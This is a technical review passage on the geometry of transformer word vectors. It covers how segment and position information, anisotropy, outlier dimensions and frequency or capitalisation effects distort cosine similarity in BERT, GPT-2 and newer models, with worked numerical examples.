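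The drop is real and large enough to matter to anyone who uses the vectors this way, but the explanation is doubtful. When two sentences share an input, every word attends to the words of both. If a sentence about dogs were paired with one about tax, the vectors for each would pick up information from the other, so unrelated sentences would become more similar. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that the marker at the start of BERT's input draws most of its context from around the boundary between the two sentences. This finding concerns the marker, not ordinary words, but it is consistent with BERT having learned to combine the two sentences to judge whether one follows the other.

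A constant shift is also unlikely to explain the drop in rank correlation. Every pair in the test consists of one first and one second sentence, so the shift applies to all of them. It could lower the correlation only by changing some pairs' cosines more than others, because lowering them all by the same amount would preserve their order.

Two further tests would separate these explanations. Running each sentence alone, but giving one of them the second segment vector, would show the effect of the segment vector without attention between sentences. Running the sentences together, but giving both the same segment vector, would show the effect of attention and position without a difference in segments. The paper includes neither test. It also doesn't compare BERT with a version trained without next-sentence prediction, although it names that task as the main source of the problem. *A Primer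 in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports the finding but calls next-sentence prediction only the likely cause.

Users can remove the contrast between first and second sentences by giving BERT a single segment, so that every word receives the same segment vector. Mickus and colleagues note that many applications do this. Position vectors still differ between a "dog" near the start of a sentence and one near the end.

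### How much of the input is left at the end

Later work put a number on what the residual connections carry through. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, showed that a BERT vector is exactly the sum of four others:

output = input + attention + feed-forward + biases

The input term is the original sum of word, position and segment vectors after all the rescaling described above. The attention and feed-forward terms collect what those sub-layers added along the way, and the last term collects the learned biases and the means that normalisation subtracts. To measure how much a term t contributes to the whole vector e, they used:

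share of t = (e · t) / (e · e)

The four shares add up to 1. In the toy case, the shifted "dog" is (1, 1), the sum of the word (1, 0) and the shift (0, 1). The word and the shift each have a share of 0.5.

Across almost 900,000 subwords from European Parliament proceedings, the input term dominated the smaller BERT's early layers but had an average share of only 0.045 in the last. The study doesn't separate the word, position and segment vectors within that share. The direct route in the earlier derivation therefore contributes very little to the last layer.

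This doesn't set an upper limit on the segment vector's influence. Mickus and colleagues warn that the four terms are not independent. An attention sub-layer receives vectors that contain s, and if it copies some of s into its output, the copy counts as part of the attention term. The decomposition divides a vector by where each piece was last computed, so it can't trace all the effects of a single input such as s.

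It does show that a good part of the vector has little to do with the word's meaning. The bias term made up as much as 23 per cent of the final output. A classifier given only this term identified the original subword 9.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 6 per cent from always guessing "the". Given only the feed-forward term, it was right 53.8 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers labelled each word with the sense most common among its nearest neighbours. This was right 64.1 per cent of the time with the attention term, 63.9 per cent with the full vector and 54.4 per cent with the input term, compared with 57 per cent from always choosing a word's most common sense. A cosine between full vectors includes all four terms, even those that contribute almost nothing to telling senses apart.

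Mickus, who co-wrote the 2020 study, later questioned how far such measurements apply beyond the model that produced them. In *Why bother with geometry?* (2023), he and Vázquez trained six translation models, three of them on the same Russian and English sentences with different random starting values. They decomposed the models' vectors in two ways and followed each term through training. The three matching models often differed from one another as much as they did from models trained on other languages. For the bias term, the correlation between changes in its cosine with the whole vector and changes in translation quality was 0.095 in one run and 0.413 in another. The study did not test BERT or examine sentence position, but the 2020 experiments used only one layer of one trained model, so their exact effect sizes may be specific to that model.

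### Position without next-sentence prediction

RoBERTa was trained without next-sentence prediction, but its vectors evidently still encode a word's position in the sentence. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, trained a linear probe to predict that position from the word's vector. The probe was almost perfect in the lowest three layers of both BERT and RoBERTa. Its accuracy fell in the upper layers but stayed higher in RoBERTa than in BERT.

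The probe shows that position can be recovered from the vectors, but not that it changes the distances between them much. Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on distances by studying outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with extreme values in nearly every vector. They traced these to the position vectors and to layer normalisation. When they set the outliers to zero, the best correlation with human ratings on one collection of sentence pairs rose from 58.6 to 63.1 for BERT and from 56.6 to 60.6 for RoBERTa (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Accuracy at judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences rose by only about one point.

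The outliers vary little from one vector to the next, so removing them may help simply because they no longer outweigh the other coordinates, and not because position had been distorting the similarities. Luo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa from scratch without position vectors, and the outliers did not appear. But that model had hardly learned to predict words. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, was 354.0, against 4.3 for the version with positions. Either the lack of position vectors or the poor learning could explain why the outliers did not appear.

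Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured position in a way that needs no probe. They ran thousands of texts through a model and split each vector into averages:

vector = overall mean + position part + text part + remainder

The position part is the average of all vectors at one position, minus the overall mean. The text part is the average of all vectors in one text, minus the overall mean. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, and one text has the values 1 and 3 for its two words while another has 5 and 7. The overall mean is 4, the position parts are −1 and +1, and the text parts are −2 and +2. In this example, each vector equals the overall mean plus its position and text parts, with no remainder.

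Averaged over BERT's layers, the position part had a relative size of 0.76 to 0.78, depending on the texts. For GPT-2, a next-word predictor that also adds learned position vectors, it was 0.76 to 0.84. Position is therefore a major source of variation, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that only meaning should change a vector. These figures don't mean that three quarters of a typical vector is position, because they compare only the strongest direction in the position parts with the strongest direction in the vectors as a whole.

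Residual connections can't fully explain why the positional pattern persists. In GPT-2, the vectors grow more than a hundredfold in length over the layers, and the vectors after the first layer are nearly perpendicular to the input vectors. The network must therefore be rebuilding the pattern across layers. This makes it more plausible that segment information also survives indirectly, even though so little of the original input remains.

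In the same results, BERT's position and text parts are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.04, and the position part occupies only about a dozen dimensions. A researcher could therefore estimate the average vector for each position and subtract it, and should lose little information about the topic. Song and Zhong also found that the positional structure may collapse in the last few layers, which many studies of meaning use.

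### Relative and rotary positions

Most current models have no position vector to subtract. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-v3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in the attention step by an angle that depends on position. Suppose that the rotation is 10 degrees per position, and that a query and a key point in the same direction to begin with. At positions 5 and 2 the model turns them by 50 and 20 degrees, so they end up 30 degrees apart. At positions 105 and 102 they are still 30 degrees apart. The score depends only on how far one word is from the other. (Real models rotate many pairs of coordinates, each at its own speed.)

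The derivation for segment vectors doesn't apply to rotary encoding. It depends on the model adding a vector at the start, which the residual connections then pass along. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) explains that rotary encoding adds no vector and instead adjusts how strongly words attend to one another. Song and Zhong measured the relative size of the position part at only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, and about 0.30 in BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, a scheme that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Both are far below BERT and GPT-2. The models also differ in size and training data, so the encoding may not account for the whole difference, but the difference is in the expected direction.

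Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, nevertheless found positional drift in a recent model, Llama 4 Scout. They repeated a block of 2,048 subwords 64 times, ran the whole input of about 131,000 subwords through the model, and compared the vectors of the same word at the end of each copy. The vectors grew further apart with each layer, but not steadily with the distance between copies. Huber and colleagues attribute the drift to rotary encoding. However, rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on position only through the distance between words, which can't produce the drift by itself. If the copies could not attend to one another, exact arithmetic would give them identical vectors, so the drift would have to come from rounding or some other part of the model. If they could, later copies had more text before them, so their contexts differed. Llama 4 Scout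 also alternates rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding, which makes the effect of rotary encoding hard to isolate.

Position can affect similarity by another route, even when scores are relative. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant filler at the beginning or end of a document and measured the cosine between the document's vectors before and after:

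| Position encoding | Filler at the beginning | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, as in BERT | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

With absolute positions, filler at the beginning also moves every original word to a new position, which could explain the larger change. Under rotary encoding, the original words keep their distances from one another, yet those models changed most. The bias remained when the researchers shuffled the sentences, so it doesn't come from writers putting important things first. They suspect it comes from training, in which programs cut off the ends of long texts and the models see early positions more often. The main comparison had only two models per scheme, so its ranking of the schemes is weak evidence. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025), which studied models that embed images and text, found the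 bias in both a rotary model and one with absolute positions, and it was again stronger in the rotary model. Both studies concern vectors for whole inputs, so they don't show how far a single word's vector moves.

Some newer models are designed to separate position from content. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined one that compresses each word's content into a single vector and handles position through a separate rotary component. Probes recovered information about people and things from the compressed vector almost perfectly. When a probe had to place a word in one of 16 stretches of the text, it was right at most 21.7 per cent of the time. Chance is 6.25 per cent, so the content vector still holds some information about position, although the paper describes the result as barely above chance.

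## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Two words picked at random are usually unrelated, so their vectors in a semantic space should have a low cosine on average. In the second-to-last layer of the smaller BERT, the average is about 0.5, and in some current models it is 0.99. Vectors like these are anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions more than others instead of spreading evenly in all directions, as isotropic vectors do.

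A high average cosine similarity is a problem when whatever raises it also changes which words come out as most similar. If every cosine were 0.5 too high, "dog" would still have the same nearest neighbours. In BERT's upper layers, the neighbours do change, and most of the effect comes from one of the 768 coordinates.

### Three measures of isotropy

The simplest measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between the vectors of randomly paired word occurrences. It is about 0 for isotropic vectors and close to 1 for vectors that all lie in a narrow cone. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used it to compare BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

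Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath introduced another measure for static embeddings, which Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, also use. For a direction c, given as a vector of length 1, it adds up an exponential over all the vectors x in the space:

ψ(c) = sum over all x of exp(x · c)

isotropy = smallest ψ(c) / largest ψ(c)

The partition function ψ is large when many long vectors point towards c. In an isotropic space it is about the same in every direction, so the ratio is close to 1. No formula gives the directions with the smallest and largest values, so researchers try only the main axes of the data.

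William Rudman and colleagues proposed a third measure, IsoScore, in 2022. It ignores where the vectors are centred and depends only on their variance. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, summarise the calculation: rotate the data onto its principal axes, list the variance along each of the n axes, and rescale that list to the length of a list of n ones. If v is the rescaled list, then:

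defect = ‖v − (1, 1, …, 1)‖ / √(2(n − √n))

A final step converts the defect into a score that is 1 if the variance is equal along all axes and 0 if all of it lies along one axis.

These measures can disagree completely. Take a cloud with a quarter of its vectors at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then either move the whole cloud ten units along the first axis, or keep only the vectors at (1, 0) and (−1, 0):

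| Measure | Original cloud | Moved ten units | Only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Partition-function ratio, along the two axes | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.65 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Moving the cloud raises the average cosine from 0 to 0.995, although the distances between the vectors stay the same. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) treats average cosine as a measure of how well separated the vectors are, but in this example it reflects only the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin. IsoScore is unaffected by the move, and unlike average cosine, it does reflect the fact that the last cloud lies on a single line. When a paper reports that a model is anisotropic, the cloud may be off-centre, stretched, or both.

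### From layer to layer

Ethayarajh ran sentences from a series of similarity tests through the three models and sampled 1,000 words per layer. The average cosine between them was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which computes a fixed vector for each word from its letters. It generally rose towards the top of each network. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

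Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, repeated the measurement with 500,000 pairs of occurrences from Wikipedia:

| Layer | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

The averages for word2vec and GloVe were 0.13 and 0.10, so static embeddings are not perfectly isotropic either.

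Most of this comes from clouds that are off-centre. Suppose the centre of a cloud is at distance m from the origin, and a typical vector is at distance s from the centre, in a direction unrelated to the others. In a space with many dimensions, the average cosine is then roughly:

m² / (m² + s²)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured both distances for the average vectors of word types. In GPT-2, s was around 0.8 times m in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times m in the last, which would give average cosines of 0.61 and 0.92. Ethayarajh, and Timkey and van Schijndel, found similar values, even though they measured single occurrences of words. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, a newer model from Google, s was 0.6 to 0.7 times m, which would give an average cosine of about 0.7.

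To correct for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine of random pairs from two other cosine measures, one for occurrences of the same word and one for words in the same sentence. Two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 look nearly identical, but if random words average 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than a typical random pair. The correction makes layers easier to compare, although it doesn't change which pairs within a layer are most similar, because it subtracts the same number from every cosine in that layer.

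### Possible causes

One explanation, which Jun Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from rare words. To predict a word, a model computes an output vector h and scores each item k in its vocabulary by the product h · w, where w is the vector for k. Training raises the score of the correct item and lowers all the others. For an incorrect item the update is:

change in w = −(learning rate) × (probability the model gave k) × h

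A rare word is almost never the correct word, so nearly all of its updates have this form. Suppose h is (1, 0.5) in one context and (1, −0.5) in another. If the model gives an unused word the same probability in both, the two updates add up to a multiple of (−2, 0). The part of h that differs between contexts cancels out, while the shared part accumulates, and the same happens for every other rare word. The model can lower the scores of thousands of rare words at once by shifting all its output vectors in the direction opposite to the shared part. Daniel Biś and colleagues later found that subtracting the average vector leaves a nearly isotropic space, as this account predicts.

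Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the explanation on models that build their vectors from characters or bytes. All of these models had high average cosines in at least one layer, although under that explanation they should be less anisotropic, because they have no long list of rare subwords. The ones that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have the highest averages. Transformers for speech had averages of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most Transformers for images were anisotropic too, while most convolutional image networks, which don't use attention, were not.

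Godey and colleagues therefore suspect the attention mechanism. They passed random inputs through an untrained Transformer layer and found that the outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. They also followed one BERT model through its training. In nearly every attention head, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions. The product of the two grew in size, and attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer items. They suggest that models need sharp attention and that the drift of queries and keys produces it.

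The arithmetic of attention makes part of this doubtful. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a remainder q, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a remainder k. The score is then:

(q̄ + q) · (k̄ + k) = q̄·k̄ + q·k̄ + q̄·k + q·k

For a given query, q̄·k̄ and q·k̄ are the same for every item the softmax compares. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the growth in q̄·k̄ can't sharpen attention by itself. A large average query could sharpen attention through the term q̄·k, by favouring certain items whatever the query. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations and did not establish a cause.

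Self-attention is not necessary for anisotropy. ELMo does not use it, yet Ethayarajh found anisotropy in both of ELMo's upper layers. Mamba, a recent design that carries information along the text in a running state, does not use self-attention either. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the raw states of a small Mamba model, which corresponds to an angle of less than 1 degree. Rare words and attention may both contribute to anisotropy, but neither explains all the cases.

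### How much one coordinate contributes

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is easy to see where a high value comes from:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(‖u‖‖v‖) + u₂v₂/(‖u‖‖v‖) + …

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, all of which comes from the first coordinate. Without that coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

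Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over their random pairs. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate accounted for 88.4 per cent of the average cosine of 0.506, leaving about 0.06 for the other 767 combined. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97 per cent, and in layer 11 of XLNet, one accounted for 99.6 per cent. No coordinate of word2vec or GloVe accounted for more than about a tenth. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors from each layer, the average cosine stayed below 0.25 in every layer of every model. They call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions, another name for outlier dimensions.

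A coordinate that has the same large value in every vector would raise all cosines but barely change their order. To test whether the outliers also affect the order, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of the same pairs with and without the largest contributor, then took the squared correlation (r²) between the two sets. A value of 1 would mean that removing the coordinate left the pattern of similarities unchanged.

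| Vectors | r² without the top coordinate |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.998 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.894 |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.343 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 |

In layer 11 of BERT, the cosines from 767 coordinates account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in the cosines from all 768. Ranking word pairs by cosine in that layer therefore mostly means ranking them by one coordinate. GPT-2 looks much better in the table because it has several outliers of similar size. Removing the top three lowers its r² in layer 11 to 0.352.

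Euclidean distance is less vulnerable than cosine similarity in BERT because it depends on the differences between vectors, so a large constant value cancels out. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the highest variance, r² between the original and new Euclidean distances was 0.990 in BERT's last layer, though only 0.434 in layer 11. In XLNet's last layer it was 0.028, so switching from cosine to Euclidean distance isn't a general solution.

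Cosine's dependence on a few coordinates would not be a problem if the model relied on the same ones. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn, in each of the last four layers, and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine hardly affected the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. Outliers often affected predictions more than ordinary coordinates did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

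The outlier dimensions respond to features that have little to do with meaning. In all four Transformers, they had distinctive values for full stops, for the first position in the input, or for both. From layer 2 to layer 11 of GPT-2, pairs of items in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for items elsewhere. Luo and colleagues similarly linked outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to the position vectors.

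### Standardising the vectors

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation as a remedy, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean over a large sample of text and then dividing by its standard deviation. Both steps matter. For example, in a space of four vectors, (12, 1), (12, −1), (8, 1) and (8, −1), the first coordinate is the outlier, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The second coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

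| Pair | Original cosine | Mean subtracted | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) and (12, −1) | 0.986 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (12, 1) and (8, 1) | 0.999 | −0.6 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean centers the points at the origin, but the first coordinate still varies most and determines which pair is more similar. After the division, both coordinates count equally, and each pair matches on one and differs on the other.

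Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 pairs of English words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the cosines with the ratings. Standardising improved the correlation in all layers of all four Transformers except the early layers of BERT, where the outlier had little influence on the order of the cosines. Subtracting the mean was usually enough, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, whose outliers have very high variance. Comparing the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values also helped, though often less.

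With standardised vectors, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Earlier studies found that this agreement falls sharply in the upper layers, and some researchers concluded that these layers lose general information about words as they specialise in the training task. This result suggests that the information is still there, but a few coordinates prevent cosine similarity from reflecting it. The test used averaged vectors, so it doesn't show that standardising makes the cosine between two single occurrences more accurate.

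Standardisation has drawbacks too. The means and standard deviations come from a particular sample of text, so two researchers who use the same model and the same sentences but different samples will get different cosines. Rank comparison avoids this problem because it needs no sample. Standardisation also gives every coordinate equal weight, including any that carry only noise.

### Do clusters require anisotropy?

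Ait-Saada and Nadif found no significant correlation between how isotropic document vectors are and how well they cluster by topic, although many researchers have assumed that making vectors more isotropic makes them better. They took BERT and RoBERTa vectors for five document collections, processed them in different ways and clustered them. Whitening, which keeps the ten main axes of the data and equalises their variance, gave the most isotropic vectors and better clusters than the original vectors did. UMAP, which rebuilds the space from a network of nearest neighbours, gave better clusters still, though it usually made the vectors less isotropic. Across 80 combinations of model, collection, layer choice and treatment, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07.

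The UMAP result is good evidence that a space can be highly anisotropic and still group texts well. The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence, because some collections are easier to sort than others regardless of treatment, and pooling them adds variation that could hide a modest effect of isotropy. UMAP keeps neighbourhoods but discards most of the original distances, so its success is weak evidence about whether BERT's original distances are sound.

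In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that a space cannot both be isotropic and have well-defined clusters. A high silhouette score requires small distances within clusters and large distances between them, while isotropy, on their account, requires large distances between all pairs of points. Both can be maximized only if every cluster has a single member.

They present this as a mathematical demonstration, but it has a gap. IsoScore rises with the cosine between the list of variances V and a list of ones:

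cos(V, 1) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / (√n · ‖V‖)

Mickus and Attieh keep the fraction's numerator, which grows as the vectors move apart, but drop its denominator, as they acknowledge among their limitations. The denominator also grows as the vectors move apart. Doubling every distance in a space leaves its IsoScore unchanged, so isotropy doesn't require large distances. Placing a quarter of the vectors at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) gives a counterexample to the general claim. These four perfectly tight clusters have an IsoScore of 1 and an average cosine of 0.

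A narrower version of the claim is true. The centres of k tight clusters span at most k − 1 dimensions, so two centres lie on a line and three lie in a plane. If a space has far more dimensions than clusters, nearly all the variance must fall in a few dimensions, and IsoScore must be low. This would explain the experimental results, which are convincing in themselves. In one experiment, Mickus and Attieh adjusted vectors of 384 numbers until a simple classifier could separate positive from negative texts. As the silhouette score rose, IsoScore fell, with a correlation of −0.808. Three other tasks gave correlations between −0.878 and −0.978.

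The same reasoning applies to the five current models that Coskun and colleagues studied as they answered multiple-choice questions. In every model, IsoScore dropped sharply between two neighbouring layers, and the vectors separated into clusters by answer at the same point. In Qwen3-8B, the silhouette score rose from 0.02 to 0.27 between those layers, and the accuracy of answers read directly from the layer rose from 33 to 96 per cent. When the researchers kept isotropy high there, the clusters did not form properly and accuracy fell. Vectors that form four clusters, one for each possible answer, in a space of thousands of dimensions have to be anisotropic. These vectors also belong to the last item of each question, so they represent a decision more than the meaning of a word.

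The conflict between isotropy and clustering mostly disappears for word meaning. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and its vocabulary has about 30,000 items, so tight clusters, one for each word, could in principle be spread quite evenly over the space. Xingyu Cai and colleagues reported in 2021 that contextual vectors do form separate clusters, with isotropy inside them, which a single score for the whole space would miss. Mickus and Attieh sensibly distinguish tasks that need graded similarity, which isotropy tends to help, from tasks that sort things into categories, which clusters help. A semantic space has to support graded comparisons, so evidence from classification doesn't show that anisotropy is harmless to it.

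### What the outlier dimensions do

Outlier dimensions may distort cosine similarity and still be useful to the model. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. They then tried to do each task using only the coordinate with the highest variance, giving one answer when its value was above a threshold and the other when it was below. On average, this lost only 2.85 per cent of the full model's performance for GPT-2, but 16.33 per cent for BERT.

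On the question-answering task, using only BERT's top outlier coordinate lost more than a fifth of the performance, but using only the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance lost 0.56 per cent. Coordinates with higher variance tended to perform better. These measurements were made after further training, which may have moved the answer into coordinates that already varied a lot. The results are compatible with what Timkey and van Schijndel found in models without such training.

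Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, identified a job that outliers do without any further training. They gave eight language models 50,000 passages of 100 words each and had them predict what came next. In the last layer, between 4 and 38 coordinates had extreme values for at least half of the passages, out of several thousand. Setting these to zero lowered the accuracy of most models and made their predictions more varied:

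| Model | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy without outliers (%) | Different predictions, full model | Different predictions without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen 14B | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |

Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different items, and "the" made up 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions.

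The outliers raise the scores of common words by a nearly constant amount. The score for each possible next word is the dot product of the last-layer vector and that word's output vector, and common words tend to have output vectors that match the outliers. Pythia's outliers favour "the" even where the right word is "States", but the other 5,000 or so coordinates favour "States" strongly enough to outweigh them. The outliers improve prediction because a common word is a good guess when the model has no better evidence. But their values are nearly the same in every context, so they contain almost no information about what a word means in a particular context, and cosine similarity gives them a great deal of weight.

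This result held for five of the eight models. The outliers in OPT-13B and Gemma had little effect on accuracy, and those in Stable LM affected it without favouring common words. BERT may also differ. Macocco and colleagues note that an earlier study found the opposite tendency in BERT, which predicted common words more often after its outliers were removed. However, BERT predicts hidden words rather than next words, and the two studies chose their outliers differently.

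These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define outlier dimensions differently and remove different numbers of them. Timkey and van Schijndel pick the coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity, Rudman and colleagues those with at least five times the average variance, and Macocco and colleagues those with extreme values in most contexts. A coordinate that is always 180 has no variance, so it would meet the first and third definitions but not the second. In GPT-2, coordinates were removed one at a time and predictions barely changed, whereas up to 38 were removed at once in the newer models.

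### Current models

Anisotropy has not gone away in newer models, but it varies enormously. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured it in 21 models using the same sentences in ten languages. For each model they also counted how many principal axes were needed to cover 98 per cent of the variance:

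| Model | Average cosine | Axes for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine similarity, but Qwen's vectors vary almost entirely along two axes, while OPT's vary along thousands. Subtracting the mean should therefore reduce anisotropy much more in OPT than in Qwen.

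The two dominant axes evidently don't hold most of the information. Holmström and colleagues found that the information that identifies a text's language lay largely in the 2 per cent of the variance outside them. They also compared four measures of how far a model shares its vectors between languages. The best measure used each vector's five nearest neighbours in the full space, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well a model trained on English tasks performed in other languages. Neighbourhoods can evidently remain informative even where random vectors have a cosine of 0.99.

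Other measurements on current models are much lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the vectors for the last token of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, against 0.8 in Pythia. These averages leave out words in the middle of a text, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

The static input vectors of language models can be nearly isotropic. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined these vectors in six recent models and found average cosines of 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model. Shravan describes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as by far the most anisotropic of the six because its mean vector has a length of 21.99, compared with 0.19 to 2.18 for the others. But a long mean vector indicates strong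 anisotropy only if the individual vectors are not much longer, and the model's average cosine of only 0.05 implies that they are much longer.

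## Frequency, spelling and length in similarity scores

If a word's vector should change only with its meaning, it shouldn't depend on how common the word is, whether it starts with a capital letter, or how many pieces the model splits it into. Such properties are confounds because they can change a cosine without any change in meaning. Several of them affect BERT's similarity scores, and the average cosine of random pairs doesn't show which ones.

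### Four possible biases

Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno (2022), in *Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings not Being Semantic?*, tested four properties: frequency, splitting into subwords, punctuation and capitalisation. They ran 1,000 random Wikipedia sentences through BERT and compared the cosines between different kinds of items in the last layer.

The test of frequency compared stopwords, very common words such as "the", with other words. Pairs of stopwords had a slightly higher average cosine than pairs of other words. Word fragments were no closer to one another than whole words. On average, punctuation marks were further apart than words, but some pairs of marks had cosines near 1. In cased BERT, which distinguishes capital from small letters, lowercase words were closer together than capitalised ones.

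These comparisons don't fully separate form from meaning. Stopwords may be close because nearly all of them are grammatical words, rather than because they are frequent. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno also suspect that the punctuation effect is a frequency effect, since commas are common and asterisks are rare.

They then measured how each property affects sentence similarity. They ran whole sentences through BERT but left out the vectors of certain tokens when averaging the rest into a sentence vector. Leaving out stopwords or punctuation brought the cosine similarities closer to human ratings of sentence pairs. Leaving out fragments made the match slightly worse, which is unsurprising because a word like "tofu", which BERT splits into two fragments, is then missing from the average entirely. On this evidence, they confirmed the frequency and punctuation biases and rejected the subword bias.

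Averaging word vectors gives "the" as much weight as "tofu", so dropping "the" should help even if no vector is biased. The stopword result therefore doesn't show that frequency distorts the vectors of the remaining words.

The capitalisation test is more convincing because the words stay the same. When Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno converted the text to lowercase, cased BERT matched human ratings much better, even though it was trained on text with capitals. Its average cosine similarity hardly changed.

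With lowercase input, cased BERT also matched the ratings clearly better than uncased BERT, although it was about 50 per cent more anisotropic. The best model in the study, a BERT with further contrastive training on labelled sentence pairs, was only slightly less anisotropic than the worst, uncased BERT. So the more isotropic model is not always better. But these models also differ in vocabulary or training, so the comparison can't show what reducing the anisotropy of a single model would do.

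### Is a shared shift harmless?

Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno argue that anisotropy is harmless if it is the same for all words, because shifting every vector in the same direction leaves each word's nearest neighbours unchanged. If only the frequent words shift, those words become more similar to one another regardless of meaning. They conclude that only this uneven shift damages a semantic space, and that methods for making vectors more isotropic should bring no substantial improvement.

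They are right about the second kind, but a shared shift is harmless to cosine only under certain conditions. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared part of length m and an individual part of length s, and that the two parts are perpendicular. Then:

new cosine = (m² + s² · old cosine) / (m² + s²)

The new cosine rises with the old one, so the order of the pairs stays the same. If the individual parts differ in length or point partly along the shift, the order can change. Take A = (0, 1), B = (0, 3) and C = (1, 1), and add (10, 0) to each:

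| Pair | Original cosine | Cosine after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.98 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0.99996 |

A's nearest neighbour was B and is now C. The straight-line distances between the three haven't changed, so the argument does hold for Euclidean distance.

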